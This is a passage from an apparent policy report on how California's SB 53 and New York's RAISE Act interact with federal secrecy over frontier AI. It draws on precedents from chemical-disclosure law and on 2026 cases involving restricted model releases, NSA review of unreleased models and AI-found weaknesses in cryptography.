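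At Tarn, the researcher who ran the pathogen test would probably qualify. A communications manager who cut the 37% figure because it looked bad probably would not, and neither would an engineer on another team who noticed the change. The contractor who scored the novices' work is not an employee.

The title of Winshell's article is slightly overstated, however. California already had a general whistleblower law, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis. That law protects any employee who tells a government agency about something they have reasonable cause to believe is illegal. The communications manager could report an unjustified redaction under it.

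That law is much less useful when a company has done something dangerous but legal. Suppose the engineer believes that Heron could help a novice start an epidemic, but Tarn has fully complied with its own vague framework. A covered employee could report the danger under SB 53, but the engineer might have no protection. The critics' objection is strongest in such cases, which could include many serious concerns because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

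New York relies on its general labour law, whose whistleblower protections are broader than SB 53's. It covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it protects reports of lawbreaking or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also covers contractors and, in limited circumstances, protects people who go to the press, which SB 53 does not.

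The Illinois General Assembly kept California's narrow definition of a covered employee but let those employees report to the state's emergency management agency as well as the attorney general. Officials in either state can keep what they learn confidential, so the public might hear about a bad redaction only if the attorney general sued or the company corrected it.

### What two chemical laws suggest

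American chemical companies have been claiming trade secrets in official filings for decades, under two federal laws with very different rules.

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, two years after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The act requires businesses to report hazardous chemicals they store or release. A business can withhold only a chemical's specific identity as a trade secret, and it must still report the chemical's general class.

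The business must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the real name, with a written case for secrecy. It has to show that:

- it has kept the name confidential
- no other law requires it to disclose the name
- disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm
- a rival could not easily work out the name by analysing the product.

Anyone can petition the EPA to release the name, and the agency has nine months to decide. The original act set a $25,000 penalty for a frivolous claim.

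The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was much looser for its first forty years. A company had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but it could mark almost anything in the notice as confidential, usually without giving a reason. The EPA seldom checked, and the claims did not expire.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained something the company claimed as confidential. The EPA has estimated that only about 330 businesses a year claim a trade secret under the right-to-know act. Roughly 400,000 facilities report under that act, so the rate is below one in a thousand.

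The strictness of the rules explains only part of that gap. The 95% includes notices in which a company hid only its sales plans or production volume, which the right-to-know act doesn't let a business claim as trade secrets. A new chemical may also be a company's most valuable invention, whereas most reports under the right-to-know act concern familiar substances such as chlorine and ammonia, which few businesses have reason to hide. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the 95% counts notices while the other figure compares businesses with facilities.

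Fracking companies mostly use existing chemicals. They list the ingredients of their fluids on a public registry, FracFocus, under state rules that have often involved little review of secrecy claims. In 2015 the EPA found that companies had withheld 11% of the ingredient entries, and that more than 70% of the disclosures withheld at least one. Novel chemicals therefore can't fully explain high rates of secrecy, although a supplier may still regard its particular mixture as an invention.

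The best evidence that checking matters comes from the Toxic Substances Control Act. The Government Accountability Office found that the EPA challenged only about 14 submissions a year, and that companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged. Neither the chemicals nor the law had changed, so the challenge itself probably led the companies to withdraw their claims. The EPA presumably picked claims that looked weak, so most of the others may have been sound. But companies were clearly making some claims they were not prepared to defend.

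Congress tightened the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. Companies must now justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them. The EPA must review nearly all claims to hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the rest.

It is harder to show that the reform reduced secrecy. In 2009 the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy group, counted about 17,000 secret identities among the more than 83,000 chemicals on the EPA's list, or roughly 20%. By February 2019 the EPA had separated out the 40,655 chemicals still in use, of which 7,757, or 19%, had secret identities. The number had fallen by more than half, mainly because the second list was shorter. The 2019 figure also doesn't show the reform's full effect, because the EPA had not finished reviewing the remaining claims.

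| | Right-to-know act | Toxic Substances Control Act before 2016 | Toxic Substances Control Act since 2016 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for secrecy | Goes to the EPA with the claim | Usually none | Goes to the EPA with most claims | Appears in the published document, where possible |
| Regulator with the full text | EPA | EPA | EPA | None |
| Routine official review | No | No | Yes, for nearly all chemical identities and a quarter of other claims | No |
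| How the public can contest a claim | Petition to the EPA | Freedom of information request | Freedom of information request | No procedure |

SB 53 gives officials less access than even the old Toxic Substances Control Act, under which the EPA at least had the full text and could challenge a confidentiality claim. Companies will probably make some redactions under SB 53 that they would drop if anyone asked about them.

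An AI regulator would also have far less to check than the EPA does. Suppose ten large developers each published one framework and four transparency reports a year, with five redactions in each document. That would be 250 redactions. An official who spent half a day on each would need 125 working days to review them all, a little over half a working year. The official would need some technical help, but California could not plausibly claim that it had too many redactions to review.

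The right-to-know act has another advantage that is harder to copy, which is that it specifies what a business must report. A business that stores chlorine has to report the chemical and the quantity, so it cannot avoid having to make a trade-secret claim by writing that it "stores various substances". Tarn can be almost that vague in a framework, as OpenAI has been. If California began reviewing redactions without specifying what a framework must contain, more companies might write vague frameworks.

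## Whether required publication works against classification

Auditors, outside evaluators and whistleblowers can check what a company has decided to hide. If federal officials made that decision instead, the same people might get no access.

Publication laws could affect the risk of classification in three ways. They might make classification harder, because they set a minimum level of public disclosure that only a change in the law can remove and normally require companies to say when they have redacted something. They might instead make it easier, because they let companies withhold information for national security reasons and set up confidential channels to officials. Or publication and classification could both increase, with companies publishing their procedures while the state classifies what models can do and how companies build them.

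### A minimum that officials cannot waive

Suppose an official at the National Security Agency (NSA) wants Tarn to take its safety framework offline. When frameworks were voluntary, a phone call might have persuaded Tarn. Now Tarn would break state law if it agreed, and the official has no power to exempt it. The official also can't classify the framework, because it belongs to Tarn and the government had no part in writing it. Congress could override the state laws, but it would have to do so publicly.

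The official could ask Tarn to redact a passage on national security grounds, which both state laws allow. But Tarn would still have to show that the redaction was necessary, and the NSA's opinion would not settle the question. California's attorney general could challenge the redaction, although a state court would hesitate to overrule an intelligence agency on what harms national security. Readers would normally see a note giving the reason for a redaction, so the public could notice if several companies suddenly removed their hacking results on national security grounds.

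This protection depends on how detailed the documents are. Tarn could satisfy the official by writing a vaguer framework, which would leave nothing to redact. Neither state requires a company to disclose that an official asked it to withhold something.

### Exceptions for federal work

The California Legislature excluded the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the New York State Legislature copied the exclusion. If a military unit lawfully used Heron to attack a foreign power grid, Tarn would not have to assess that risk or mention it in a transparency report. Tarn would probably still have to report an incident in which the unit lost control of Heron and someone was hurt, because the definition of that kind of incident does not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

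Section 5(d) of SB 53 goes further, because it makes the act yield to a developer's federal contract wherever the two strictly conflict. Suppose Tarn builds a modified version of Heron for an intelligence agency. The agency is a third party, so handing over the model for use would count as deployment and Tarn would owe the public a transparency report. The contract could change that in two ways:

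- If it forbids Tarn to reveal the test results, Tarn must still publish a report, and should mark what it has left out.
- If it forbids Tarn to reveal that the model exists, Tarn cannot publish a report without breaking the contract. SB 53 gives way, and readers see neither a report nor a redaction.

The exception covers the whole act, including its whistleblower protections. A company and an agency can therefore agree to set aside part of a state law, and SB 53 does not require them to tell California they have done so. New York has no such exception, so Tarn would still have to produce a report there, even if heavily redacted, unless federal law overrode the requirement.

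California could also lose access to incident reports. Cal OES may let companies follow a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, even if that rule does not require them to send reports to California. If the federal government classified the reports it received, a company could comply with SB 53 without California officials seeing any of them. New York requires companies to send its office copies of their federal reports when they file them, though it could hardly insist on copies of classified reports.

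Both states also limit which officials may read internal-use reports, and California uses the "need to know" wording of classified work.

Together, these clauses make it easier to keep federal work on AI secret. But most of them reduce public disclosure less than they seem to, because the US Constitution already limits a state's power to regulate federal operations, and federal law overrides conflicting state law with or without such a clause. The contract exception gives up more, because a contract is not a federal statute and does not ordinarily displace state law. It does not, however, give any agency the power to classify a company's research.

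### Publishing procedures while guarding capabilities

SB 53 requires Tarn to publish how it sets danger thresholds, who reviews the results and how it protects unreleased weights. It doesn't require Tarn to publish the weights themselves, the training recipe or the details of an attack that Heron discovered, so the government could restrict all of these without removing anything from Tarn's website.

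Required publication and classification would conflict over test results. The public can learn something about what Heron can do from its 37% score on the pathogen-growing test, and SB 53 requires a summary of such results. If officials decided that scores were sensitive, companies would have to redact them or describe them more vaguely.

Proposals to secure AI companies like defence sites mostly concern protecting model weights and methods, which would not stop the companies from publishing the same safety documents. In his 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted researchers to work in rooms built for handling classified material. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for officials to work with companies on protecting their technology from hackers and insiders. So far the companies have made most of these security decisions themselves, and SB 53 requires the large ones to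 describe some of their security practices.

Security clearances could weaken outside checks more. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger to California's attorney general or to a federal authority. But if the report contained classified information, giving it to state officials who lacked clearance could be a federal crime, and a state law cannot protect anyone from federal prosecution. The employee would have to take the report to a federal body instead, possibly the one that wanted the information kept secret.

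### Nuclear tests under federal control

The clearest example of classified testing involves nuclear weapons. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, had been evaluating its models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024. Anthropic did not publish the results. The agency shared only high-level findings with the company to protect sensitive nuclear information, so federal officials knew more about these risks than the company that built the model.

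None of the disclosure laws yet applied to that system card. SB 53 now requires large developers to summarise the assessments they carry out under their frameworks, but they cannot summarise details they never received. They may also redact information where necessary to comply with federal law or protect national security.

This case supports the idea that publication and classification can coexist. Readers learned that the tests took place and who ran them, but not how the model performed. The case is weak evidence that AI is becoming classified, because the secrecy comes from nuclear weapons rules far older than the transparency laws.

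### Models that only some people can use

In April 2026, Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations, including Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview before its full release. They were to use the model to find and fix security flaws in critical software, according to the law firm Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned to release the model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

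The companies announced these restrictions publicly and presented them as their own. OpenAI also told everyone, including its enemies, roughly how dangerous it considered Astra. A classified programme would have tried to hide that assessment.

SB 53 probably applied to both models, assuming they passed the compute threshold. Under the law, a model is deployed once its developer makes it available to any third party for use, even if only a few people get it. The law exempts models shared mainly so that others can develop or evaluate them. Anthropic might have argued that Mythos Preview was still under evaluation, but its partners were mainly using it to check their own software. A company that restricts a model to forty customers must therefore still publish a transparency report, which is a useful limit on secrecy.

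A model that officials stop before release is harder for outsiders to see. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the Trump administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

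That would be a big step towards state secrecy, but the column doesn't name the models or the legal power officials used. A company might have obeyed an order or taken advice it was free to ignore. When US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable earlier in the year, outsiders at least knew the model and the reason.

No state law would require a company to reveal that officials had talked it out of releasing a model. Giving the model to the NSA for evaluation is not deployment, and a cancelled release does not trigger a transparency report. Cal OES might hear about the model if the company was also using it internally, but only through a confidential summary that need not mention the NSA.

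### The unpublished cryptographic discoveries

The cryptography that protects internet traffic depends on mathematical problems that should be too hard for an attacker to solve. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of that mathematics while testing unreleased models in 2026. Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, saying they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

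Three days earlier, the NSA and two other federal bodies had given the first public warning, announcing that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but declined to name the affected algorithms. His agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he said that questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

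The same discovery can therefore be a company secret at OpenAI and classified information in a government file. Executive Order 13526 would cover an NSA report on the weakness, but not automatically the notes of the OpenAI researcher who found it.

The companies and the government seem to have decided on the secrecy together, with officials gaining influence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried as The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The NSA was also considering three restrictions:

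- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.
- Companies would have to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. It noted that the government often requires clearances for private-sector staff on sensitive federal work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that officials had "correctly" decided that choices about "who sees what when" were theirs to make.

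Cryptography has already moved some way towards classification, judged by who decides what is withheld, who may see it, what happens to people who disclose it and who can force its release. Officials are influencing what companies withhold, and access may come to depend on clearances. There is no sign yet that a company researcher would go to prison for disclosing information, or that courts would be unable to order a company to produce its findings. But if a clearance rule took effect, the researchers it covered would probably have to sign agreements with the government, which could carry heavier penalties.

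There is a good argument for withholding the methods for now. A company can often fix an ordinary software flaw with an update, but fixing a weakness in the mathematics means replacing the cryptography wherever people use it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Many other organisations will take longer, and publishing an attack before they finish would expose them.

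But secrecy has costs too. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) complained that official statements left the public to work from "breadcrumbs". As he understood it, the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. Others tried to work out the details themselves, including Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library. He inferred from NSA guidance that the undisclosed attack might work against common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Soghoian worried that people acting on guesses would rush the replacement and take important systems down.

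Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds* that in the guidance, the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods, but did not say that anyone had broken them. A partial warning like this is difficult because officials can hardly tell people what to replace without giving clues about what is weak.

Soghoian also asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it had, and only people with access to classified records could say. He wanted people from outside the intelligence agencies to help decide when the government keeps a vulnerability secret.

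The disclosure laws probably did not require anyone to publish the discoveries, because the models were unreleased and no transparency report was due. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human supervision. A model that helps a person break encryption may therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage the person does. If a company had assessed whether its model could carry out such an attack alone, Cal OES should have received a confidential summary.

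European officials may learn more later, because the EU code treats help with cyberattacks as a systemic risk. A signatory that released one of these models in the EU would have to give the AI Office the relevant test results. A request from the NSA would not justify redacting those results, but a formal American restriction on the findings might.

### What the companies published anyway

On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal research version of Claude had found the results. One paper describes new methods for attacking the standards with a quantum computer, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the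 attack poses no immediate threat because it would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

No disclosure law required Anthropic to publish these papers. It first showed the results to outside cryptographers and the US government, then released them for others to scrutinise. A company in close contact with the NSA could still publish serious cryptographic research in 2026. But Anthropic published the findings that were of no practical use to an attacker and withheld the ones that affected encryption in use, so the papers are poor evidence of what a company would do with a dangerous result that it wanted to publish and officials wanted to suppress.

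OpenAI's disclosures about the Hugging Face attack were more damaging to the company. Since Cal OES had concluded that SB 53 did not require a report, OpenAI could legally have said much less. Still, the victim had already announced the attack, and OpenAI limited what outside investigators could examine.

| Case | Who decided what to withhold | Whether a disclosure law applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
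| Nuclear tests of Anthropic's models | National Nuclear Security Administration | Not in 2025; SB 53 now applies but allows redactions |
| Claude Mythos Preview's limited release | Anthropic | Probably SB 53, which requires a transparency report |
| Astra's restricted hacking abilities | OpenAI | Probably SB 53, which requires a transparency report |
| Models that officials reportedly stopped | Federal officials, at least in part | At most, confidential summaries of internal use |
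| Weaknesses in cryptography in use | Anthropic, OpenAI and federal officials | Probably none that required publication |
| Lattice-cryptography papers | Anthropic, after showing them to the government | None required publication |
| OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | No report was due under SB 53, according to Cal OES |

The state laws worked best where a company released a model to at least a few customers, and required almost nothing to be public where federal officials had the most influence. This favours the view that publication and classification can increase at the same time. None of the reported federal actions seems to have relied on an exception in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which counts against the idea that the laws prepared the way for classification.

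### How Congress restricted chemical accident scenarios

A law covering American chemical plants is a precedent for what happens when security officials object to required disclosure. In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require risk management plans from plants that held large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Each plan had to include a worst-case scenario showing how far a toxic cloud or an explosion could reach and how many people lived within that distance. It also had to cover more likely accidents, the plant's accident record over the previous five years, and its programmes for prevention and emergencies.

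About 15,000 plants filed plans around the first deadline, in June 1999. The act made the plans public, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had intended to put them all online. The FBI and others objected that a searchable national list would help terrorists choose the plants where an attack would kill the most people. The EPA agreed not to post the scenarios. But anyone could still request the whole database under the Freedom of Information Act and post it online.

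Only Congress could close that route. It passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which President Clinton signed on 5 August 1999, about six weeks after the plans were due. The act exempted the scenarios from freedom-of-information requests for at least a year while the executive branch weighed the risk of terrorism against the benefits of disclosure. The Justice Department concluded that putting the scenarios online would make an attack more likely. The EPA concluded that public access would encourage plants to prevent accidents. In August 2000 they issued a joint rule intended to account for both findings.

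| Information | How the public could get it under the 2000 rule |
| --- | --- |
| Accident history, prevention and emergency programmes | Online |
| Some technical assumptions in the scenarios, such as wind speed | Online |
| Whether a particular address might be within reach of an accident | By asking the EPA about the address |
| How far a release could travel and how many people it could affect | On paper, in at least 50 federal reading rooms |

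Visitors to a reading room had to show identification. They could see the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, plus those near their home or workplace, and could take notes but not photocopies. These rules made it tedious to copy the national database but still let people look up a plant near them.

This restriction was not classification, since nobody needed a clearance and an official who deliberately released a restricted scenario faced a fine rather than prison. Plants still had to write the scenarios, and most had to hold a public meeting about them, though small plants could post a summary instead. A plant could also lift the restriction on its own scenario by publishing it.

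Online access proved less durable than access through the reading rooms. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the EPA took the plans off its website, although people could still request the unrestricted parts. It put much of that information back online in 2024 and removed it again in 2025. The EPA could make these changes without a new law because the statute guaranteed public access but did not require online publication.

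The precedent gives some support to the claim that a disclosure law sets a minimum level of disclosure that officials cannot remove on their own. But it also shows how quickly a legislature can lower that minimum when security agencies ask. Procedures remained easy to find, while information about the worst consequences was kept in a guarded room, which is close to what the third view predicts for AI.

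AI companies' frameworks differ from the EPA plans in several ways. The EPA held every plan, so Congress could limit access by restricting what officials could disclose. AI companies publish their frameworks on their own websites, where anyone can copy them. To restrict those documents, the government would have to stop companies from speaking, which would raise a much harder First Amendment problem than closing a government database.

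An attacker could also learn from a chemical scenario where to strike and roughly how many people might die. No one can learn how to make a pathogen from Tarn's 37% score. A method for breaking encryption is more dangerous than either because anyone who has it can use it from anywhere, but the disclosure laws do not require companies to publish such methods.

Reading rooms suit local hazards such as chlorine tanks, because the people most at risk live nearby and can visit a federal building to read about the danger. An AI model could harm people anywhere, so a reading room for AI would probably need to admit qualified researchers from across the country and let them publish their conclusions.

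Finally, Congress was restricting its own disclosure law, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws. The 1999 act overrode inconsistent state rules but expressly left states free to release accident data they had collected under their own laws. A federal AI secrecy law might override both state laws unless Congress included a similar clause, in which case much of what California and New York require companies to publish could stay public.

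### What to watch for

The next system cards for models with strong code-breaking abilities will be a good test of whether the laws resist classification. If companies still publish results on hacking and mark what they remove, the laws are still securing a minimum of public information. The evidence would be stronger if a state publication requirement led a company to refuse an official's request to withhold something, or if an attorney general made a company restore a passage it had redacted for national security. A system card that left out hacking results without explanation would suggest that the laws are not resisting classification.

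Showing that the laws had prepared the way for classification would require evidence that companies or officials were using the exceptions. For instance, federal contracts might begin to forbid publishing safety results, or Cal OES might accept a federal incident-reporting system that kept its reports classified. Such contracts would be hard to spot in California, where a company doesn't have to announce that it is relying on section 5(d). A dispute might come to light first in New York, whose law has no such exception and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

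If publication and classification are growing together, safety frameworks should stay online while details about capabilities disappear. A company might replace a score in its system card with a statement that federal officials had reviewed the model, and the NSA's proposed clearances might become compulsory for some researchers. Outsiders could check for this by counting the procedures and numerical test results each company publishes every year. A drop in results but not in procedures would fit this view. If both fell, the laws would be failing to protect even the minimum they require companies to publish.
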